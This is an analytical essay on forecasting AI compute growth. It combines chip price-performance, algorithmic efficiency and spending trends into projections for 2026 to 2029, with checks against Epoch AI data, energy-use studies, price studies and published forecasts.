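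The best factor for forecasting how many tokens a megawatt can produce is about 2, because an operator with a GB300 would run it at a speed where it works well. A company that needs 160 tokens per second for every user may really get 30 times as much from Rubin, but that factor can't be multiplied into a chain of yearly gains. Koparkar gives the GB300 an advantage of up to 15 times over Hopper, the previous generation, also on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Multiplying 15 by 30 gives 450 for the step from Hopper to Rubin, which is right only if both maxima occur at the same speed per user.

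### A checklist for a published product of gains

- Look for improvements that appear under two headings. Number formats, sparsity, cooling and any total for "algorithms" are the usual ones.
- Find out whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity or power limits the workload, and drop any gain that doesn't relieve that limit.
- Check what share of the work each gain covers, and whether developers actually use the feature.
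- Ask whether anyone measured the gains together. In the examples above, the joint gain was between 0.3 and 1.3 times the product.
- Make sure that the old and new systems run the same model at the same accuracy, with equally mature software.
- Keep one unit throughout: per chip, per dollar or per megawatt.
- Treat "up to" as the maximum of a curve. Find the speed per user at which it occurs, and how close the older system is to its limit there.

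## Relating chip gains to the growth of AI compute

Faster chips are only one of the ways developers get larger training runs. The compute of a run is the product of four terms:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time

100,000 H100s, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, perform about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half months. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

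### How the four terms have grown

| Term | Yearly factor | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6 | chips in leading AI clusters, 2019–2025 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.6 | 16-bit speed in the same clusters |
| Utilisation | 1.1 | 22 models with published or estimated utilisation |
| Training time | 1.4 | frontier language models since 2020 |

The first two figures come from *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck by the investment firm BOND that credits Epoch AI for the data. The other two come from Epoch AI's analyses of utilisation and training time.

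The four factors multiply to 3.9x a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. The gap may arise because the first two rows describe the largest clusters, while the training figure describes models. The second row also leaves out the speed a developer gains by switching a run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

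On a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, or 48% among the five largest models. Longer training runs have contributed about a third since 2018. That leaves a fifth to a quarter for faster chips, although the factors in the table imply a share of about a third. Either way, better transistors and chip designs explain only a minority of the growth.

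Training time can't keep growing for long. A developer who starts later has better chips and algorithms and can overtake a very long run before it ends. Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

### Four trends and what they measure

These are Epoch AI's figures as of November 2026:

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Period | Method |
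|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 | since 2020 | estimated FLOP of the largest language models |
| Training cost | 3.5 | recent years | chips and energy, counting only the part of a chip's life that the run uses |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | since 2024 | estimated units × peak 8-bit speed |
| Chip price-performance | 1.49 | 2023–2025 | peak speed × bits, per dollar of chip price |

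The sales figures are estimates because most chip companies don't publish how many they sell (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit operations (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*).

For price-performance, Epoch AI adds up 24 kinds of chips each quarter:

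performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The figure depends on which chips customers buy as well as which are for sale, so a better chip raises it only as buyers switch to it. The price covers the accelerator but not the server, network or building.

### Checking the trends against each other

Training compute grew by a factor of 5 a year and training cost by a factor of 3.5, so compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4. Using more chips or training for longer raises compute and cost in the same proportion, so neither changes this ratio. The 1.4 is therefore the growth in price-performance multiplied by the growth in utilisation. If utilisation grew by a factor of 1.1 a year, price-performance grew by a factor of 1.3.

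Two other estimates are consistent with the factor of 1.3. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the rate in its title. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. Performance therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by 1.9, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.3.

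These estimates are based mostly on chips from before Blackwell, which may be why the newer figure of 1.49 is higher. But the interval for training compute alone is consistent with any ratio from 1.1 to 1.7, so this check can't distinguish 1.3 from 1.5.

Chip sales allow a second check. If the computing power bought grows 2.5-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold, spending on chips should grow about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's quarterly data, which track spending directly, show a 1.6-fold rise, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025. The close match is partly luck, because the computing power bought rose 3.1-fold that year and price-performance 1.9-fold, both well above trend, and the two deviations largely cancelled out.

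The two series also use different periods and units. The sales trend runs from 2024 into 2026, while the price-performance trend covers 2023 to 2025. Sales are measured only in 8-bit operations. In the price-performance data, the GB300 delivers 1.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200, probably because it is faster in 4-bit arithmetic. If so, price-performance measured only in 8-bit operations would have a growth factor below 1.49, and spending would account for more of the growth in sales.

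Sales also differ from the total stock of chips. Total capacity grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The stock can grow faster than sales for a few years after a surge like the one in 2023, when sales grew about sixfold.

Training compute has grown twice as fast as chip sales. Longer runs and better utilisation explain part of the difference. Without them, training compute would have grown 3.2-fold a year (5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.1)), which is still 1.3 times the growth in sales, so a frontier run must be using a growing share of the world's new chips. This fits with the growth of leading developers such as OpenAI, whose computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Newly installed capacity worldwide grew 2.7-fold in 2025.

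Because several of these sources of growth have limits, the trend of 5 a year could slow in stages:

| What has stopped growing | Growth in training compute per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Training time | 3.6 |
| Also utilisation and the frontier run's share of new chips | 2.5 |
| Also spending on chips | 1.5 |

Peak speed is also becoming a poorer measure of what the chips can do in inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

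### Price-performance rises in steps

The quarterly averages below are calculated from the spending and price-performance that Epoch AI lists for each chip. They are scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
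| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

For more than a year, nearly everyone bought the H100, and its price fell only slightly. The average then more than doubled in five quarters as Blackwell replaced the H100. By the end of 2025 most buyers had switched, and the average rose only 2% in the last quarter.

A forecaster who extended the 6% annual growth of the flat stretch would predict a 1.2-fold gain over three years, while one who extended the annual doubling that followed would predict an 8-fold gain. Even the overall trend depends on the method used to estimate it. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 1.40-fold growth a year, or 2.7-fold over three years, instead of the 3.3-fold gain from the fitted trend.

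Even if new chip generations arrived at regular intervals, the growth rate measured over a few years would depend on how many of them fell within that period. Suppose a new generation doubles price-performance every two years and nothing changes in between. Long-run growth is then a factor of 1.41 a year. But a three-year period contains either one doubling or two, so the measured growth is a factor of either 1.26 or 1.59 a year.

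A useful comparison is between two chip generations at the same stage of adoption. The H100 reached 63% of spending in the second quarter of 2023, and Blackwell reached 60% two years later. Price-performance rose 2.27-fold between those quarters, or 1.51-fold a year. Moving both dates back by one quarter, when each generation had just under half of spending, lowers the annual gain to 1.32-fold.

Another step may be starting now with Nvidia's Rubin chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not yet recognised any revenue from Rubin in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A three-year estimate will therefore include all of Rubin's gain if it starts in mid-2026, but none of it if it starts after buyers have switched.

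### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) compares individual training systems. In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s, which together could perform 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The data center being built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was to reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2026. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

Much of this growth comes from spending. A leading system cost $4 to 5 billion in 2024, and Nesov expected Abilene to cost $22 to 28 billion, a growth rate of 2.35 times a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 figure just about plausible, but the 2030 figure plausible only if AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

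If someone does build the $140 billion system, computing power will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Once spending stops growing, only price-performance is left. At 1.4 a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes

years = ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 7.60 ÷ 0.336 = 22.6

so it would arrive around 2050. The answer is quite sensitive to the yearly factor:

| Yearly growth in compute | Years for a 2,000-fold increase |
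|---|---|
| 3.55 | 6 |
| 1.56 | 17 |
| 1.49 | 19 |
| 1.4 | 23 |
| 1.3 | 29 |

Nesov also argues that the later compute would be less useful, because developers are running out of text. A very sparse mixture-of-experts model may need 240 training tokens for each active parameter. Under the 6-FLOP rule, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov thinks developers might reach that number by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but that this probably wouldn't work well.

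He was also unsure whether training models to reason would give them new abilities or only bring out those they already had. This doubt now looks weaker. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Better models make it more likely, though not certain, that there will be enough revenue to pay for $770 billion systems.

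### Replies to the argument

One commenter expected price-performance to improve unusually fast until 2030, partly because competition would reduce Nvidia's profit margins. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them entirely would be a one-time saving of 2.8 of the 22.5 years. If margins fell before 2030, the contrast with the following decades would be even sharper.

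Another commenter preferred to work from the supply of chips:

training compute = FLOP/s per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share used in one run × training time

He expected the first three factors to grow 1.35×, 1.65× and 1.5× a year, or 3.3× together, close to Nesov's 3.55×. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, has similar numbers, including growth of about 1.7× a year in the area of AI chips produced. After the slowdown, the commenter expected efficiency to grow 1.2× a year and production 1.3×, or 1.56× together, which shortens the wait from 23 years to 17. Letting spending grow 10% a year in Nesov's version has nearly the same effect, since 1.1 × 1.4 is 1.54.

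Improvements in price-performance might also slow when spending growth does. Chipmakers fund research from their sales, and each new process node costs more to develop than the last. If AI companies stopped increasing their chip purchases each year, there would be less money to keep price-performance improving by 1.4x a year. Sales of chips for phones and other products would still fund some of that research, so a complete halt seems unlikely.

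A commenter on Nesov's essay argued that AI progress may not visibly slow until 2031 or 2032, even if growth in compute slows by 2029. Developers need time to learn how to use very large systems, and they could keep finding better algorithms with the chips they already have.

Epoch AI gives a separate reason to expect a slowdown, which doesn't require investors to run out of money. Investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for a much larger one, and larger projects take longer:

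| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

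Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Extrapolating OpenAI's growth gives a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but longer lead times delay it to around 2035. The estimate is rough, and determined builders can move faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

### Spending, power and memory in 2026

The largest known training runs have already fallen behind the trend. Grok 4's run, the largest Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, took about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest known run has therefore grown by a factor of about 2.6 a year since GPT-4's release. According to a chart maintained by the writer Dror Poleg, the most expensive known run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's, which means the highest known cost has roughly doubled each year. Growth may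 have slowed, or developers may have stopped publishing enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs.

Spending on data centers is still rising, but companies are finding it harder to pay for out of income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, growth in spending would depend on higher revenue, borrowing or new investors.

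Plans for the largest sites suggest a slowdown before 2028. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest data center in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Two more doublings would bring the record to 6 million by January 2028, but the largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, will have 3.7 million. Nesov's $140 billion system would need about 15 million. Developers could still reach that capacity by training across several sites.

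The evidence on power is mixed. Developers added 25 gigawatts of new projects to the US pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, about half as much as in the previous quarter, according to Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026). Capacity under construction in North America's main data-center markets fell from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts over the year. But 25 gigawatts in one quarter would have been exceptional in 2024, and some of the largest AI sites are far from the main markets.

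Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the supply of processor dies did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. More wafers from TSMC's newest nodes would therefore not have produced many more accelerators. Supply can still jump. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Google's TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. If memory stays scarce, its price could offset part of buyers' gains from better chips, and price-performance would then improve more slowly than chip speed.

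## Multiplying the gains over three years

If chip price-performance grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, the combined gain is a factor of 4.47 a year. A forecaster can check that rate against changes in energy use and prices between 2023 and 2026 before extending it to 2029.

### A check against energy use

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many questions small language models answer correctly for the power they draw. It tested more than 20 "local" models, which use at most 20 billion parameters per token and can run outside a data center. About half of the million queries came from real ChatGPT conversations, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For each year, the study paired the best local model with the best local accelerator.

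| Year | Model | Accelerator | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models (71.3 ÷ 23.2) and 1.7 to better accelerators (293 ÷ 171). Because accuracy per watt is accuracy divided by power, these factors multiply to the total whether or not the gains are independent. The gains weren't independent, because the 2023 accelerator couldn't have held the 2025 model. GPT-OSS-120B needs about 60 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, and the Quadro has 24.

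Newer accelerators also answer faster, so accuracy per joule rose more, by a factor of 18. Models again contributed a factor of 3.1, and accelerators contributed a factor of 5.9. An 18-fold rise over two years is a factor of 4.2 a year, close to the 4.47 from multiplying the central rates.

That match is mostly luck. The factor for models measures the increase in correct answers, not the computation saved, so a model that starts at 23.2% can improve by at most a factor of 4.3, and one that starts at 71.3% by at most 1.4. Over two years, 3.1 is also only 1.75 a year, well below 3. The factor for accelerators looks too high instead. Over two years, 5.9 is 2.4 a year, but Nvidia's data sheet for the Quadro dates from 2019 and the M4 Max came out in 2024. Over those five or six years, 5.9 is only about 1.4 a year, in line with the price-performance trend.

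### A check against prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates what running a model through a benchmark cost between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. It then fits the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date to estimate how fast the cost of a given score fell.

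Their main sample excludes any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one. The table gives the factor by which costs fell each year, with 90% intervals, on GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and AIME (competition mathematics).

| Sample | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample, all models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Main sample, open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
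| The same, after dividing by hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| Every open-weight model | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore interpret the faster fall in other models' prices as a sign of shrinking profit margins. Based on the table's figures, that effect is a factor of 1.2 a year for GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 for AIME. Gundlach and colleagues then divide the open-weight figures by the gain in hardware and attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithms.

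In its hardware step, the paper makes a small error by treating Rahman's 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. That gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, instead of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would leave about 3.6 for algorithms, and dividing by 1.49 would leave 3.1.

The split credits algorithms with whatever is left over, so it can't confirm that the gains multiply. The open-weight total is a better test. Costs fell by a factor of 4.6 or 4.7 a year, and the central rates, which come from chip prices and training runs, predict 4.47. This is the best support for the central rates, but the remainder also includes distillation and better serving software, and the result depends heavily on the sample. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware alone would explain. The main sample suits a buyer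 who always picks the cheapest adequate model, but it favours models that happen to do well on these benchmarks.

Gundlach and colleagues also describe their result as similar to the factor of 3.1 for local models. But that factor covers two years instead of one, and it measures accuracy at a given power instead of cost at a given accuracy.

### Slower declines in a broader price index

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Half of the fall came in two months when cheap new models appeared, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

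The whole interval lies below 4.47. One reason is that Zhu gives every listing equal weight, however few people use it. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell 7-fold a year unweighted and about 21-fold when weighted by tokens. Sellers can also keep savings as profit instead of lowering prices. But these explanations may not be enough, because even the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 1.6-fold a year.

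Price per token also doesn't account for reasoning models using more tokens per task. Zhu also built an index of price per completed task, but has withdrawn the result from an earlier version. The current estimates range from a 1.6-fold fall per year to a 2.2-fold rise, and every interval is consistent with no change. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given performance falls 13-fold a year. The index can't show whether they are right, partly because it covers only 14 of the 87 models behind their estimate.

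The per-token index is a good reason to take slow growth seriously, especially since it stopped falling in 2026, but the per-task index isn't evidence for either side.

### Three cases from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029

Suppose a developer spends the same amount on computation each year, adjusted for inflation, and neither utilisation nor the length of training runs changes. Effective compute then grows by

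three-year gain = (price-performance factor × algorithmic factor)³

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance per year | 1.3 | 1.49 | 1.6 |
| Algorithms per year | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Product per year | 2.6 | 4.47 | 9.6 |
| Price-performance over three years | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Algorithms over three years | 8 | 27 | 216 |
| Total over three years | 18 | 89 | 880 |

In the central case, a dollar at the end of 2029 buys 3.3 times as much computation as it does today, and each operation achieves as much as 27 operations do now. The low price-performance figure is based on older chips, and the central figure is based on the trend that includes Blackwell. The algorithmic factors are based on known innovations, the central estimate for training, and combined benchmarks.

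The total gain could exceed the high case. Anson Ho's best guess of a 10-fold gain a year from algorithms would give a total of about 3,300 with central price-performance. A developer who halves the length of the number format during these three years could also get up to twice as many operations per dollar, which Epoch AI's price-performance measure doesn't count. This one-time gain would raise the central case to at most 180.

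The starting date favours the hardware term, because most buyers should switch to Rubin within these three years.

### Adding growth in spending

Growth in spending multiplies the total. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows 15.6-fold in three years, which raises the central case from 89 to about 1,400 (89 × 15.6).

| Yearly growth in spending | Example | Three-year growth in spending | Central case with spending |
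|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant spending | 1 | 89 |
| 1.7 | worldwide spending on AI chips | 4.9 | 440 |
| 2.5 | rate that Genewein and colleagues use | 15.6 | 1,400 |
| 3 | OpenAI's spending on compute | 27 | 2,400 |
| 4 | Anthropic's spending on compute | 64 | 5,700 |

The last two rates, from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, cover all of each company's computation, not just training. Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would take it to about $2.5 trillion a year, so the bottom row is better read as a description of the recent past than as a forecast.

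### How much each source contributes

Each source's share of the growth is the logarithm of its gain divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the sources. The table assumes that transistor density grows by a factor of 1.08 to 1.25 a year and that a square millimetre of chip still costs the same.

| Source | Yearly factor | Natural logarithm | Share at constant spending | Share with spending at 2.5 |
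|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.08–1.25 | 0.08–0.22 | 5–15% | 3–9% |
| Rest of price-performance | 1.38–1.19 | 0.32–0.18 | 22–12% | 13–7% |
| Algorithms | 3 | 1.10 | 73% | 46% |
| Spending | 2.5 | 0.92 | none | 38% |

If TSMC raises its prices as fast as density grows, transistors add nothing to the gain per dollar. Even at constant prices, they have little effect on the total. With everything else fixed, raising density growth from 1.08 to 1.25 a year multiplies the three-year total by 1.55, while raising the algorithmic factor from 2 to 6 multiplies it by 27.

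Hardware gains come out lower when estimated from transistors per dollar and speed per transistor. Transistors per dollar might grow by a factor of 1.1 a year, and speed per transistor in a fixed number format by 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.32. Using 1.32 instead of 1.49 lowers the central three-year total from 89 to 62. A forecaster who thinks Blackwell made the recent trend look unusually good has reason to prefer 62.

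### If growth in compute slows

The central case takes its algorithmic factor of 3 a year from a period when training compute grew four- or fivefold a year, but at constant spending compute grows only 1.49-fold a year. Part of the historical algorithmic gain depended on larger runs, so the 89-fold gain over three years is best read as the part of total growth that doesn't come from spending. It is too high as a forecast of progress if spending stopped growing.

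We can correct for this using the exponent of 0.42 from the comparison of transformers with LSTMs. If compute grew fivefold a year while algorithms gained a factor of 3, scale accounted for a factor of 1.97 (5^0.42) in the algorithmic gain and everything else for 1.53. With compute growing only 1.49-fold, scale contributes 1.18 (1.49^0.42), so the algorithmic gain falls to 1.53 × 1.18, or 1.8 a year.

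*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) assumes that the historical ratio between algorithmic progress and compute growth continues, so that each tenfold increase in compute brings a 5.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. On that assumption, if compute grows 1.49-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.34-fold a year.

| Assumption at constant spending | Algorithms per year | Product per year | Three-year total |
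|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms unaffected by compute | 3 | 4.5 | 89 |
| Partly dependent, compute previously grew 4-fold | 2.0 | 3.0 | 26 |
| Partly dependent, compute previously grew 5-fold | 1.8 | 2.7 | 19 |
| Historical ratio between the two continues | 1.34 | 2.0 | 8 |

The middle rows seem the most reasonable if spending stops growing. They may even overstate the gains for a developer who already trains transformers. With only the factor of 1.53 that doesn't depend on scale, that developer's total would be 12.

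Spending therefore can't always be multiplied in as a separate factor. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, compute grows 3.7-fold, and the same correction gives an algorithmic factor of 2.65. The three-year total is then (3.7 × 2.65)³, or about 960. Multiplying the constant-spending total of 19 by the 15.6-fold growth in spending would give only 300, because it leaves out the extra algorithmic gain from larger runs.

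### Combining the uncertainties

The high case assumes that price-performance and algorithms both turn out high. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, that is less likely than either one turning out high alone. A better range treats each error as a distance on a logarithmic scale and combines the distances like the short sides of a right triangle:

distance for the three-year total = 3 × √(a² + b²)

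Here a and b are the natural logarithms of the high value divided by the central value for each of the two yearly factors. The 3 is there because an error in a trend repeats in each of the three years.

For algorithms, ln(6 ÷ 3) is 0.693. For price-performance, ln(1.6 ÷ 1.49) is 0.071. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.697, and three times that is 2.09. Since e to the power 2.09 is 8.1, the upper end is 89 × 8.1, or about 720, instead of 880. The same steps with the low values give a lower end of 25 instead of 18. Almost all of the range's width comes from algorithms, so better data on chips would hardly narrow it.

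Each optimistic factor a forecaster adds makes the overstatement worse. Suppose spending grows 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4. Multiplying all three high values gives 880 × 64, or about 57,000. Combining the distances instead gives an upper end of about 17,000. If each high value had a 5% chance of being exceeded, the combined gain would have about a 5% chance of exceeding 17,000 but only about a 1% chance of exceeding 57,000.

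The errors aren't fully independent. Impressive algorithms attract investment, and larger budgets pay for the runs that make some algorithms worthwhile, so algorithms and spending may well turn out high together. That would move the upper end back towards 57,000. Errors in price-performance and algorithms, by contrast, can partly cancel in the product, because estimates from the price data attribute to algorithms whatever hardware doesn't explain, so overestimating one means underestimating the other.

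### Comparison with published projections

Published projections usually include growth in spending, so the right comparison is with the central case at 1,400, before the correction for scale.

| Projection | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Product per year | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case, spending at 2.5 | 3.7 | 3 | 11 | 1,400 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3.75 | 3 | 10, rounded down | 1,000 |
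| Notes for an AI 2027 update | 4.5, slowing from 2028 | 6.3 | 28 at first | about 13,000 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, current trends | 4.5 | 3 × 3 | over 30 | over 27,000 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, moderate scenario | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 125 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, rapid scenario | 2.5 | 8 | 20 | 8,000 |

Genewein and colleagues use almost the same inputs as the central case, so nearly all of the difference comes from rounding. Their three-year total would be 1,420 without rounding. Without spending, the total would be 91 unrounded and 64 rounded.

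The second projection comes from a forecaster's rough notes of May 2025, written to inform an update of AI 2027's timelines forecast. It differs mainly in algorithms. The forecaster estimated algorithmic gains of about 4-fold a year from the available evidence, then raised the figure to 6.3 because some innovations are worth more at larger scale. The forecaster expects compute to grow 4.5-fold a year through 2027, with the rate falling to 1.55-fold between 2028 and 2031. If the rate falls evenly on a logarithmic scale, compute grows about 54-fold over the three years to the end of 2029. Algorithmic gains of 6.3-fold a year multiply that by another 250. This algorithmic figure is probably too high even on the forecaster's own assumptions, which include slower growth in the number of researchers from 2028.

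MacAskill and Moorhouse get their high current rate by multiplying 4.5 for compute and 3 for training algorithms by a third term, another 3 for improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting, tool use and synthetic data. This last factor is an informal estimate by Anthropic. Over three years it multiplies the total by 27, more than any other difference in the table. If it is right, the central case leaves out a lot of progress, and algorithms as a whole improve by a factor of 9 a year, close to Anson Ho's guess of 10. But there is little evidence for it, and some of these improvements only help a model that uses more computation on each answer.

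MacAskill and Moorhouse's two scenarios are averages over a decade. In the moderate one, compute grows 10,000-fold in ten years before power and other limits stop it, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion. In the rapid one, AI systems speed up AI research enough to raise the algorithmic factor to 8. They think such a feedback loop is about as likely to accelerate progress as to fade. The three cases above don't include this feedback loop, apart from whatever help AI already gave researchers during the years the trends cover.

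They also multiply training progress by growth in the computation available for running models, and calculate that "AI research effort" grows 25-fold a year or more. That figure describes the combined output of all AI systems, so it isn't comparable with the table's rates for a single training run.

### Why the multiple doesn't measure capability

A total of 89 means that a developer could get the result that would take 89 times as much computation with 2026 chips and algorithms. How much better the model would be also depends on how capability is measured.

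In the small transformers described earlier, the avoidable part of the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093. If that held at larger scales, 89 times the effective compute would lower the avoidable part by 34%, and 1,400 times would lower it by 49%.

Benchmark scores also rise by less and less as they approach 100%. Gundlach and colleagues fitted GPQA-Diamond scores to cost and date. In their main sample, a model that answers 50% of the questions would reach about 79% at ten times the cost, 93% at a hundred times and 98% at a thousand times, which is still less than double the original score. This is a correlation across models, and it concerns the cost of inference, not training.

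The same increase can matter a great deal in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant little, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about law and science. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 89 is a bit more than a third of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and a factor of 1,400 is a bit more than half. We can't predict from these fractions which new abilities would appear.

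Some improvements have no equivalent in compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that more reinforcement learning lets a model do tasks it couldn't do before, however much compute it used at inference. For such tasks, the saving in inference compute relative to the older model is infinite.

A developer may also use the gain to run longer tasks. In the price data, the cost of running the best available model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Redwood Research says the cost per task rose because newer models can finish longer tasks. At the task length where current frontier models succeed half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a human, and Redwood Research says this share hasn't risen as models improved. If so, efficiency gains have gone into work that was previously out of reach, and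 neither the price of a fixed task nor an effective-compute multiple measures the value of that work.
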